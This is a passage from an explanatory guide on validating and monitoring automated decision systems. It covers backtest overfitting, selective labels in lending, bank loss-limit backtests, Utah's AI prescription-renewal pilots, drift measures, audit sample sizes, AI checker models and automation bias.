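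The lender would face the same risk if it used a language model to read the notes on old applications. In the earlier example of a town whose largest employer closes, the model might have been trained on news of the closure and so refuse employees who applied before anyone in the town knew about it.

### The best of many tries

Even with clean data, a backtest will mislead people who try many rules and keep the best. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its annual ratio measured over one year will vary around that with a standard deviation of about 1. A single worthless strategy has a modest chance of looking good, but on average, the best of 100 will measure about 2.5, which would impress most investors.

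The average best result follows from a standard approximation. For *N* independent strategies over *Y* years, it is

[0.423 × *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.577 × *z*(1 − 1/(2.718 × *N*))] / √*Y*,

where *z*(*q*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *q*. With 100 strategies and one year, this gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 4 years | 16 years |
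|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

More data helps, but slowly. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that it takes 43 years of data to be 99.9% confident that a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is not noise, even for a single strategy that was not selected from a larger set.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this reasoning into a correction. Instead of asking whether a strategy beat zero, an analyst asks whether it beat the best result to expect from that many worthless strategies. Call that bar *SR₀*. With *T* returns and a measured ratio *SR*, the deflated Sharpe ratio is

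Φ[(*SR* − *SR₀*) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s* × *SR* + (*k* − 1)/4 × *SR*²)].

Here Φ converts the result into a confidence level between 0 and 1. The ratios are per period, so daily returns need daily ratios. The skewness *s* measures whether extreme results are mostly gains or losses, and the kurtosis *k* measures how common extreme results are. Both matter because a strategy with small, steady gains and rare, huge losses can look safe for a long time.

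Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.5 over one year of roughly normal daily returns. The confidence level is above 99.9% if the firm tried only that strategy, but a little over 80% if the strategy is the best of 100 it tried.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) shows how high the threshold can be. After 545 logged trials, and with 139 days of test data, the threshold for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized. None of the study's portfolios came close to that.

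The correction depends on an accurate count of the strategies tried. An analyst who tried 300 but remembers five would set the bar for a year of data at 1.2 instead of 2.9. This mistake is easy to make because people forget the versions they abandoned. Software that searches for strategies automatically can test hundreds in an afternoon, but it can also keep count. The system in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) records every distinct strategy its search evaluates and uses that number in the correction. Someone still has to judge how many of the trials were really different, because 100 small variations on one idea are less likely to produce a good result by luck than 100 separate ideas.

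Bailey, López de Prado and others also proposed two related checks, which *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) summarises. The minimum backtest length is the number of years of data needed to keep the best result expected from luck alone below a chosen level. A firm that tries 100 worthless strategies needs about 6.4 years of data to keep the best one's expected Sharpe ratio down to 1. To estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, a firm repeatedly splits the data in two, picks the best strategy on one part and ranks it among all the strategies on the other. The probability is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks in the bottom half.

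*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell, Lent and Stauth, 2016) compared backtests of 888 trading strategies with their later performance. The strategies came from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and tested them, and each had at least six months of later results. Differences in backtested Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the differences in later ones. The more often a user had backtested a strategy, the larger the gap between its backtest and its later performance, which is what selection by luck would produce.

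Those later results were noisy too. Over six months, luck alone moves an annual Sharpe ratio by about 1.4 either way, so even good backtests would have predicted the later results poorly. Some features of the backtests, including volatility and the largest fall from a peak, were better predictors than the Sharpe ratio. A machine-learning model that combined many features explained 17% of the differences in later results among strategies not used to train it.

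The lender's analysts can fool themselves in the same way. Suppose they compare 20 equally good versions of the model, and chance separately moves each one's measured monthly profit by about 10,000 either way. The version with the highest measured profit will look about 19,000 a month more profitable than it is.

### Loans that nobody made

A trading firm can look up how a share's price moved whether or not it bought any, though a large enough order would have changed the price. The lender learns only whether the people it lent to repaid, not whether the people it refused would have. This gap, known as selective labels, affects the comparison the lender cares about most, between the system and its old underwriters.

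Suppose the underwriters approved 6,000 of 10,000 applications in a typical past month. Leaving referrals aside, the new system would have approved 5,500 of those 6,000, plus 700 that the underwriters refused. We again assume that each loan either earns 300 or loses 2,700.

| Who would approve | Applications | Share that default | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5,500 | 8% | 330,000 |
| Underwriters only | 500 | 14% | −60,000 |
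| System only | 700 | Unknown | 42,000 if 8% default, −126,000 if 16% do |
| Neither | 3,300 | Unknown | 0 |

The underwriters made 270,000. The system would have made 372,000 if 8% of its extra 700 borrowers had defaulted, and 204,000 if 16% had. It would have made more than the underwriters only if the default rate in this group was below about 13%, and the records contain no outcomes for these borrowers.

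The model may give these applicants an average risk of 8%, but it learned that figure from approved borrowers with similar data. The underwriters looked at both groups and rejected these applicants, perhaps because of something an employer told them on the phone. If so, the 700 are riskier than their scores suggest. If the underwriters were merely prejudiced or overcautious, the scores may be right.

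The simplest remedy is to limit the claim. The backtest does show that refusing the 500 loans that only the underwriters approved would have saved 60,000, because those outcomes are known. A lender can test a stricter rule on its own records but not a more generous one. Limiting the claim is safe, but a lender that only tests stricter rules will never find out that it has been refusing good customers.

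Analysts can also make an assumption about the missing outcomes, which lenders call reject inference. They might assume that refused applicants default 1.5 times as often as approved ones with the same score. The default rate among the 700 would then be 12%, and the system would perform slightly better. The assumption adds no information about the 700, so it is more useful to report the default rate at which the answer changes, which is 13%. Managers can then ask the underwriters whether they think the true rate is higher.

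Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have a record of whether they repaid. But the other lender may have charged them a different rate or lent them a smaller sum, and people whom every lender refused are still missing from the data.

A lender can also compare its underwriters' decisions. If it assigned files at random and one underwriter approved 70% while another approved 50%, the lenient one's records include borrowers the strict one would have refused. A study of bail judges used the same idea. The comparison works only if the two underwriters received similar files, and it provides no information about applicants whom even the most lenient underwriter turned down.

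The most direct remedy is to approve some of these applicants at random and record how many default. If their true default rate is 16%, each loan loses 180 on average, so 100 loans would cost 18,000. The measured rate would usually fall between 9% and 23%, which is too wide a range to show whether the true rate is above 13%. With 400 loans the range narrows to between 12% and 20%, but the cost rises to 72,000. The results take two years, and some of the borrowers will have debts they can't repay. Managers have to decide whether the results justify the cost, the delay and the harm to borrowers, and they may reasonably limit such loans to small sums.

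### Counting breaches of a loss limit

Banks also backtest their models of trading losses, where the outcome is always known. A bank's model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, so a sound model should average 2.5 breaches over 250 trading days. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, sorts the results into three zones: green for up to four breaches, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more.

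If breaches are independent of each other, the chance of exactly *k* in a year is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the chances for each zone gives the first column of percentages below. The second repeats the sum for a faulty model whose losses exceed the limit on 2% of days.

| Zone | Breaches | Sound model | Model with twice the breaches |
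|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A sound model therefore gets a yellow result about one year in nine, while the faulty one gets a green result 44% of the time. Suppose a supervisor oversees 100 banks, 90 with sound models and 10 with this faulty one. In an average year, about ten of the sound models and five of the faulty ones will get yellow results. Treating every yellow result as proof of a faulty model would be wrong two times out of three, and ignoring them all would miss half of the faulty models.

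The supervisor has to find out why the breaches happened. The bank may have entered positions wrongly, or its model may leave out a risk that its traders have taken on. The traders may also have changed their positions during the day, so that the loss came from trades that weren't in the model's calculation. Or markets may have moved much more than usual. The bank needs to correct wrong data or improve a model that leaves out a risk, but it may not need to do either if the breaches were a run of bad luck.

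The dates and sizes of the breaches help in judging the model. Five breaches in one week of a market crash suggest that the model adapts too slowly, while five spread over the year look more like chance. A loss just over the limit and a loss ten times as large each count as one breach, so the count alone doesn't show how large the losses were.

The decision affects how much money the bank must set aside. Under the committee's original 1996 rules, a bank held capital of at least three times its average loss limit, and the multiple rose through the yellow zone to four in the red. A bank can also avoid breaches by setting its limit too high, which requires it to hold more capital but makes its model look better than it is. A year with no breaches is therefore weak evidence of a good model, and a sound model has such a year only about 8% of the time.

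### Validation and the American guidance of 2026

The people who built a system are likely to miss faults in its backtest, because they chose the data, the costs and the number of tries. Validation is a check by people who did not build the system. A validator at the lender could rebuild a few dozen old files from the original forms to see whether the analysts used any information that arrived later. They would also ask how many versions the analysts had tried and what they had assumed about the 700 applicants.

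From 2011, supervisory guidance called SR 11-7 set out how banks in the United States should backtest their models. The three federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns whether the model's design, including its data and assumptions, makes sense. Outcomes analysis, which includes backtesting, compares the model's predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks for changes in customers, products or markets that make the model less accurate.

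The guidance also describes "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get the model changed. All three are necessary. An outside consultant who understands the lender's selective labels may have no power to delay the launch, and a senior manager with that power may not know what to ask. According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank arranges its departments. This helps small firms that have no validation team, but a busy firm could also use it to justify having a colleague of the developers do the review.

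Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. The guidance also covers models that banks buy, even though the seller may keep the code and data secret. The bank can still compare such a model's predictions with its own customers' outcomes.

The guidance is not binding. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models, as an automated lender would.

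Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The lender's default score would count as a model, but its 40% limit on repayments would not on its own. Simple rules can still do great damage, as Knight Capital's dormant code did, so a bank would be unwise to test only what the definition covers.

A larger omission is generative and agentic AI, which the regulators left out because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to work out many of the risks for themselves. The older approach fits these systems poorly because, as Ren and colleagues point out, it assumes that a validated version will keep doing the same thing with the same inputs until the bank changes it. A language model may answer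 differently each time, and the company that hosts it may update it without the bank's involvement. A backtest of an earlier version is then weak evidence of how the current one will behave.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency wrote in the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". There was no sign of that request by early December 2026.

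The office did issue a framework for its own examiners in November, which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence" in the framework, following a presidential order. It suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more harm, so a simple program that can move money may need more checking than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no requirements for banks, but it indicates what examiners may ask about.

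## Live trials and monitoring

A system that did well on past applications can still go wrong on its first day of live use. A data supplier may send incomes in a new format, applicants may rush through a new web form, or the payout software may misread an approval. Careful firms release a system in stages so that an early fault affects few people.

### Release in stages

The example lender could use four stages.

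| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system scores every application for a month, but underwriters decide them all | Complete data, and an explanation for most disagreements | A validator |
| Small live share | The system decides 500 applications a month, for small loans only | About 2% wrong when underwriters recheck all 500, and no faulty letters or payouts | The credit manager |
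| Randomised comparison | A random half of applications go to the system and the rest to underwriters | Fewer wrong decisions, and no rise in early missed payments | The credit manager and a compliance officer |
| Wider use | The system decides 9,000 applications and refers 1,000 | Monthly monitoring | The credit manager, who renews the approval every year |

Silent running adds little work, because the underwriters would have decided the applications anyway. It exposes missing data and slow connections and produces a list of disagreements. Based on the backtest, the system and the underwriters would disagree on 1,200 of 10,000 applications. A senior underwriter could decide 100 of those without seeing either answer. But silent running does not solve the problem of selective labels, because the underwriters still choose who gets a loan.

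Running the model on a small share of live cases tests everything around it, such as the letters and payouts. The bank supervisors in the Senior Supervisors Group recommended much the same sequence for trading programs in their *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015). A firm first runs a new algorithm in a trading venue's test environment. It then releases the algorithm with limits on prices, position sizes, and the number of securities and markets it trades. These limits serve the same purpose as the lender's cap on loan size.

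The supervisors also warned against letting developers test their own code or put it into live use, and wanted independent risk staff to approve changes. At the lender, the analysts who built the model would gather the evidence for each stage, and someone else would decide whether it was good enough. The note describes what supervisors considered sound practice, but doesn't measure whether firms that follow it have fewer failures.

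Random assignment matters in the third stage because other comparisons can mislead. Last year's underwriters may have worked in a better economy, and underwriters who choose which files to hand over may pick the easy ones.

Even a randomised comparison takes a long time to show a difference in profit. In the favourable version of the backtest, the system earned 102,000 more than the underwriters on 10,000 applications, or 10.2 per application. Profit on a single application varies far more than that, with a standard deviation of about 645, because most applications earn 300 or nothing and a few lose 2,700. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, when the standard deviation is *s*, each group needs about

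15.7 × *s*² / *d*²

applications. That comes to about 63,000 in each group, or more than a year of the lender's business, and the last defaults would arrive two years later.

Wrong decisions are quicker to count. If the underwriters were wrong on 4% of applications and the system on 2%, rechecking about 1,140 files in each group would give the same chance of detecting the difference. At 20 files a day, checking both groups would take 114 person-days. The lender would probably have to approve wider use based on error rates and early missed payments, then wait about three years to learn which method earned more.

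### What a run of clean cases proves

Suppose underwriters recheck 250 of the system's decisions and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of a clean run of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

With 250 cases, both versions give 1.2%. A system with that error rate would make no errors in 250 cases about one time in twenty.

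| Clean cases in a row | True error rate could still be | Wrong decisions in 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 523 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 107 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

The calculation assumes that later cases will resemble the reviewed ones and that the reviewers would have noticed every error. If reviewers notice only 80% of errors and find none in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%.

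### Utah's trial of automated prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began letting a chatbot from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for common medicines. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out three phases of physician review. Physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they had reached one. From then on, physicians would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

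If physicians had found no errors in the first 250 renewals, the true error rate could still have been 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000. But the agreement used how often physicians agreed with the system as a benchmark and set no minimum, so the first 250 did not have to be free of errors.

A second Utah pilot, run by Legion Health for psychiatric medicines, does have pass marks. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's requirements, the system passes the first stage if physicians agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions (at most four disagreements), and the second if they agree with more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine). A system that barely passes could still have a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6% after the first stage, or 1.6% after the second, at the same 95% confidence level.

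| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.1% |

The second stage is much the stricter test, but by then the prescriptions have already gone to pharmacies.

Doctronic's early results would not have met Legion's standard. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. At that rate, 250 recommendations would produce about 22 disagreements. Agreement rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either the first physician or a second one accepts it, which still leaves seven or eight disagreements in 250. This way of counting favours the system because the second physicians examined cases that the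 first had questioned, so they could only raise the agreement rate. Second opinions on the renewals that the first physicians accepted might have lowered it.

A disagreement is not necessarily an error, however. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the disputed 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* say reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. If two physicians agree only about nine times in ten, even a good system may not reach a 98% pass mark unless its reviewers tend to defer to its recommendations. The severity of disagreements may be more informative than their frequency. About three months into the trial, a status note in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*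 listed ratings for the disputed cases ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has also started an independent evaluation.

Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can leave the first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is a considerable improvement, because the original list had 192 medicines in nine classes, from allergy tablets to blood thinners. Under the old count, if only ten of the 250 clean cases had involved blood thinners, the error rate for those medicines could still have been 26%.

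A group that reaches the number moves forward only if it has also met the benchmark and the state approves the change. Who should judge the evidence has been contentious. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The state declined because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, as it explained in a published letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). In July, Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. Outside clinicians had reviewed the plan before launch, and the licensing board now has a working group that discusses pilots with the state.

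The count ought to start again if the company changes the system to approve more requests, at least for the cases the change affects. The system referred 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians thought 31% of those referrals overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might spare patients delay, but the new version would approve cases that the earlier one referred, and the earlier reviews contain no such approvals.

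### Five things to watch

After release, people at the lender can follow five kinds of information, which arrive at very different speeds.

| Information | Example at the lender | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of files with no income figure | The same day | Changes in applicants' lives that the data don't record |
| Decisions | Approval and referral rates | The same day | Wrong approvals and wrong refusals that offset each other |
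| Overrides | Share of checked decisions that underwriters reverse | Within days | Errors that underwriters also make |
| Complaints | Appeals against refusals | Within weeks | People who give up or borrow elsewhere |
| Outcomes | Loans 90 days behind within two years | Up to two years later | Everyone the lender refused |

Outcomes are the best evidence of whether approvals were sound, but they come too late to limit the damage. If the system began approving bad loans in January, the lender would have to wait two years for that month's full two-year default rate, and would approve more than 130,000 further loans in the meantime. Analysts can use earlier signs, such as the share of borrowers who are 30 days late after three months. These are better for detecting sudden trouble than slow trouble, since a borrower with savings may keep paying for a year after losing a job.

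Overrides are harder to interpret, because a fall in the override rate could mean either that the system has improved or that underwriters have stopped looking closely. The lender can tell which by having a second underwriter recheck some of the files the first one left unchanged.

Overall figures can also hide a problem in a small group. If self-employed people make up 5% of applicants and their approval rate falls from 60% to 40%, the overall rate falls by only one percentage point. Analysts therefore need to break the figures down by type of applicant, branch and product.

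Utah's scheme also draws on people outside the company. Renewals from Doctronic's system carry a label, so pharmacists know to look for mistakes and can send any renewal to a physician. In later phases, the company has to report how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Monitoring works best when specific people are responsible for each figure. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits individual diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for drift.

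### Measuring drift

Lenders often measure a change in their applicants with the population stability index. An analyst sorts scores into bands, compares each band's share of applications now with its share when the lender tested the system, and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over all the bands. If a band's share rises, both factors are positive, and if it falls, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the total, and the index is zero only if no share has moved.

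| Predicted chance of default | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 30% | 24% | 0.013 |
| 3% to 6% | 25% | 23% | 0.002 |
| 6% to 14% (referred) | 10% | 16% | 0.028 |
| Above 14% | 35% | 37% | 0.001 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.044 |

Analysts usually treat an index below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change. The lender's index of 0.044 would therefore cause no concern, yet referrals have risen from 1,000 to 1,600 a month. At the old pace, reviewing them would take 80 of the five underwriters' 100 working days a month, up from 50. The cut-offs don't account for which band matters to a particular lender, so the lender should monitor the referral rate separately.

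A small number of new cases can raise the index even when nothing has changed. If the old shares come from a large sample, chance alone produces an average index of about (number of bands − 1) / (number of new cases), so a branch with 100 applications in ten bands would average 0.09.

The index also compares only the scores, which can stay the same while the risk they represent changes, as in the earlier example of the town whose largest employer closes. Analysts have to detect that kind of drift by comparing predictions with what borrowers do, starting with the earliest missed payments. A high index may also be harmless. For example, an advertising campaign that attracts younger borrowers could shift the scores considerably without making them less accurate.

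### How many decisions to audit

These totals don't directly show whether individual decisions are right. To check that, the lender needs an audit sample of randomly chosen cases, which underwriters decide afresh without seeing the system's decisions. If an underwriter and the system disagree, a second underwriter can settle the case. Files that someone referred or complained about don't belong in the sample, because they are likely to contain more errors than the rest.

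Suppose the system's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, so that it makes 360 wrong decisions a month instead of 180. The chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least *c* errors is

1 − Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), with *k* running from 0 to *c* − 1.

Setting *p* to 4% gives the chance of catching the change in a month, and setting it to 2% gives the chance of a false alarm.

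| Cases audited each month | Alarm at | Catches a doubling | False alarm | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 errors | 72% | 18.3% | 7.5 |
| 150 | 6 errors | 56% | 8.2% | 7.5 |
| 150 | 7 errors | 39% | 3.2% | 7.5 |
| 600 | 19 errors | 88% | 3.6% | 30 |
| 150, plus 450 more if the first 150 contain at least 5 errors | 19 errors in all 600 | 67% | 2.1% | 11.6 on average while the rate is 2% |

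If the lender audits 150 cases, it can miss fewer changes only by accepting more false alarms. Auditing 600 reduces both, but takes 30 of the underwriters' 100 days. If referrals had also grown to 1,600, audits and referrals together would need 110 days. The two-step plan in the last row is a reasonable compromise because most of the extra auditing happens only in months that look suspicious.

Whether the larger sample is worth its cost depends on how often the system deteriorates. After the error rate doubles, the 600-case audit takes 1.1 months on average to raise an alarm, and the 150-case audit with an alarm at seven errors takes 2.5 months. The difference amounts to about 250 wrong decisions. The larger audit costs an extra 6,750 a month, so if the error rate doubled once every two years, the lender would spend about 640 for each wrong decision it prevented. That could be good value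 if most of the errors were approvals of people very likely to default, but not if most were borderline cases.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly fault 1% of good decisions, they add about six errors to the 12 expected in a sample of 600. The average count is then 18, one short of the alarm, even though the decisions are no worse. The lender therefore has to base its alarm threshold on several months of real audits, not on the assumed 2% error rate.

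### False alarms and long watches

A lender with many alarms will often get false ones, even if each alarm has a low false-alarm rate. If it watches 20 independent measures, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm in a month, it will get at least one false alarm in 46% of months. Because real trouble is rare, a large share of alarms will be false. If the error rate doubles for one month in every 24, about half the alarms from the 600-case audit will be false, as will about two thirds of those from the 150-case audit with an alarm at seven.

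People who get many false alarms tend to respond late or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. It is a serious problem in hospitals. Drew and colleagues, in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), counted more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units in 31 days. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and 89% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. They did not measure how many real emergencies staff missed because of the noise. In finance, Knight Capital's staff did not act on automated emails about a fault before the market opened on the day of its 2012 loss.

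The lender can reduce the problem by giving every alarm an owner and a specific response. If an analyst can't say what anyone would do when a measure crosses its limit, the measure belongs in a monthly report. Raising the limits also cuts false alarms but slows detection, as the audit figures show.

Attention also declines when nothing happens, as Bainbridge warned. In an experiment by Mackworth (1948), volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, with little further decline. Someone who watches approvals scroll past all day is in a similar position, though the size of the decline may differ in an office. An audit sample avoids much of this, because the underwriter has to decide each case and can work in short sessions.

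### When a second model does the checking

A second AI model can recheck 9,000 decisions a month, which is too many for underwriters. Under Doctronic's agreement with Utah, for example, a language model reviews all patient interactions for quality and safety.

Suppose the lender's checker catches 80% of wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 2% of right ones. It would flag 144 of the 180 wrong decisions and 176 of the 8,820 right ones. Underwriters could review those 320 flags in 16 person-days, and 36 wrong decisions would remain. This looks far better than an audit of 600 random cases, which would find only 12 wrong decisions.

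The checker catches far fewer errors if the two models share weaknesses. Suppose half of the 180 wrong decisions come from incomes that software misread from payslips, and the checker uses the same figures. It would catch none of those 90 errors and 80% of the other 90, leaving 108. Two language models can also share errors without sharing any input, because their makers trained them on similar text. This may be why the nine AI judges that Hill describes added so little to one another's votes.

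The lender can make shared errors less likely by giving the checker different evidence. A checker that reads the original payslip can catch a misread income, which even a better model can't do if it uses the same wrong figure. Using a model from another company may also help, though similar training data limit the benefit.

Underwriters then have to audit the checker by reviewing a random sample of the files it passed, because the files it flagged don't show what it missed. In the first case, 0.4% of the passed files contain a wrong decision, and in the second, 1.2% do. Finding no errors in a sample of 250 would barely distinguish the two cases, because the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The lender would need about 750 files with no errors to show that the rate was below 0.4%.

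Planting known errors takes less work than auditing a random sample. If underwriters put 50 faulty files through the checker and it catches 40, its true catch rate for errors of that kind probably lies between 66% and 90%. But people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so planted files can't replace the random sample. The audit also has to start again after either model changes, since an update may give the two models a new shared weakness.

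### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property-listing company, ran a programme called Zillow Offers that bought and resold houses, using an algorithm's price estimates to guide its offers. The company had to predict what each house would sell for some months later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that in 2021 Zillow misread a fast-moving pandemic market, overpaid for houses and had to sell them at a discount. The relation between a house's features and its future price had drifted from what the company expected.

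In mid-October, Zillow paused new offers and blamed a shortage of labour. About two weeks later, it said it would close the programme and cut its workforce by a quarter. According to Fortune (2021), it by then held 9,800 houses, had agreed to buy another 8,200, and expected to lose 5% to 7% on them. The company was offering about 7,000 houses to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. At that price, the expected loss was $20,000 to $28,000 a house.

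The programme brought in $6 billion of the company's $8.1 billion revenue that year, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022). The business of buying and selling houses lost $881 million in 2021, after losing $320 million in 2020 (Grice, 2022). Zillow's results show that this business lost $342 million in the last quarter of 2021, and that the whole company had a net loss of $528 million for the year. Since the business was already losing money in 2020, drift probably doesn't account for all of the 2021 loss.

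Zillow faced the same delay as a lender, because it learned whether it had overpaid for a house only when the house sold. The population stability index might not have helped, since the houses could look much the same while the market changed. Such a firm can get an earlier warning from the share of owners who accept its offers. If that share jumps, the offers may have become too generous.

Zillow's pricing staff could have provided another warning, but The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that managers who wanted to buy houses faster had limited the staff's freedom to change the algorithm's prices. When an analyst cuts an offer because houses on a street have stopped selling, the firm avoids a bad purchase and learns that its model may be out of date.

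## Reviewing decisions one by one

A lender can have an underwriter check each of the system's decisions before it takes effect. The underwriter might work through the whole file again or only glance at the screen, but their name goes on the decision either way. Checking 1,000 files at 20 seconds each takes less than six hours, compared with 50 working days at the old pace of 20 files a day.

### When a review does more good than harm

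A reviewer who corrects wrong decisions can still increase the total number of errors by overturning right ones. Suppose an underwriter reviews 1,000 of the system's decisions, of which 20 are wrong. The underwriter corrects 60% of the wrong decisions (12) and mistakenly overturns 2% of the right ones (about 20). The number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to about 28.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

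*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In the example, the left side is 0.012 and the right side is 0.0196. The two sides are equal when the error rate is *f* / (*c* + *f*), which for this underwriter is 0.02/0.62, or 3.2%, and the underwriter makes the results worse when the error rate is lower than that.

| Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 6.3% |
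| 60% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 2% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 5% | 7.7% |

Halving the number of mistaken reversals helps more than raising the share of wrong decisions the underwriter catches from 60% to 90%. With a 2% error rate, there are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if the underwriter is more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

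This count treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a repair is worth *V* on average and a spoiled decision costs *W*, the condition becomes

*e* × *c* × *V* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *W*.

For the underwriter's changes in the example to be worthwhile, correcting a wrong decision must gain at least 1.6 times as much as overturning a right one loses. By the lender's figures, approving an applicant with a 30% chance of default loses 600 on average, and refusing one with a 5% chance gives up an average profit of 150.

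| What the underwriter changes | Gain from 12 repairs | Loss from 20 spoiled decisions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals to refusals | 7,200 | 3,000 | +4,200 |
| Refusals to approvals | 1,800 | 12,000 | −10,200 |

The same underwriter therefore helps when checking approvals but does harm when checking refusals, at least if the lender counts only its own money. Even checking approvals costs more than it saves, because at the old pace each file takes 15 worth of an underwriter's time, or 15,000 for 1,000 files. Reviewing every decision makes sense only if errors are more common or more harmful than in this example.

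### The incentive not to check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A possible example is in Catalonia, where officials use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officials disagreed with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials may have had good reason to agree about many low-risk prisoners, but so little disagreement suggests that they let many doubtful ratings stand.

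Some of this is a reasonable response to how rarely checking finds an error. An underwriter has to check 50 files on average to find one error if the error rate is 2%, and 200 if it is 0.5%. Each file still takes as much effort to check, so as the system improves, the underwriter finds fewer errors for the same work.

Dell'Acqua models this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter can follow a machine's recommendation or make an effort to find the right answer. Suppose the burden of that effort equals 10% of the value of a right answer. The effort is then worthwhile only if the machine has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the chance is 15% for each candidate, the recruiter checks every one and gets them all right. If it is only 5%, the recruiter checks none and gets 5% wrong, so the better machine leads to worse decisions. The model assumes that careful people never make mistakes,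 but the example still works if they are right 97% of the time.

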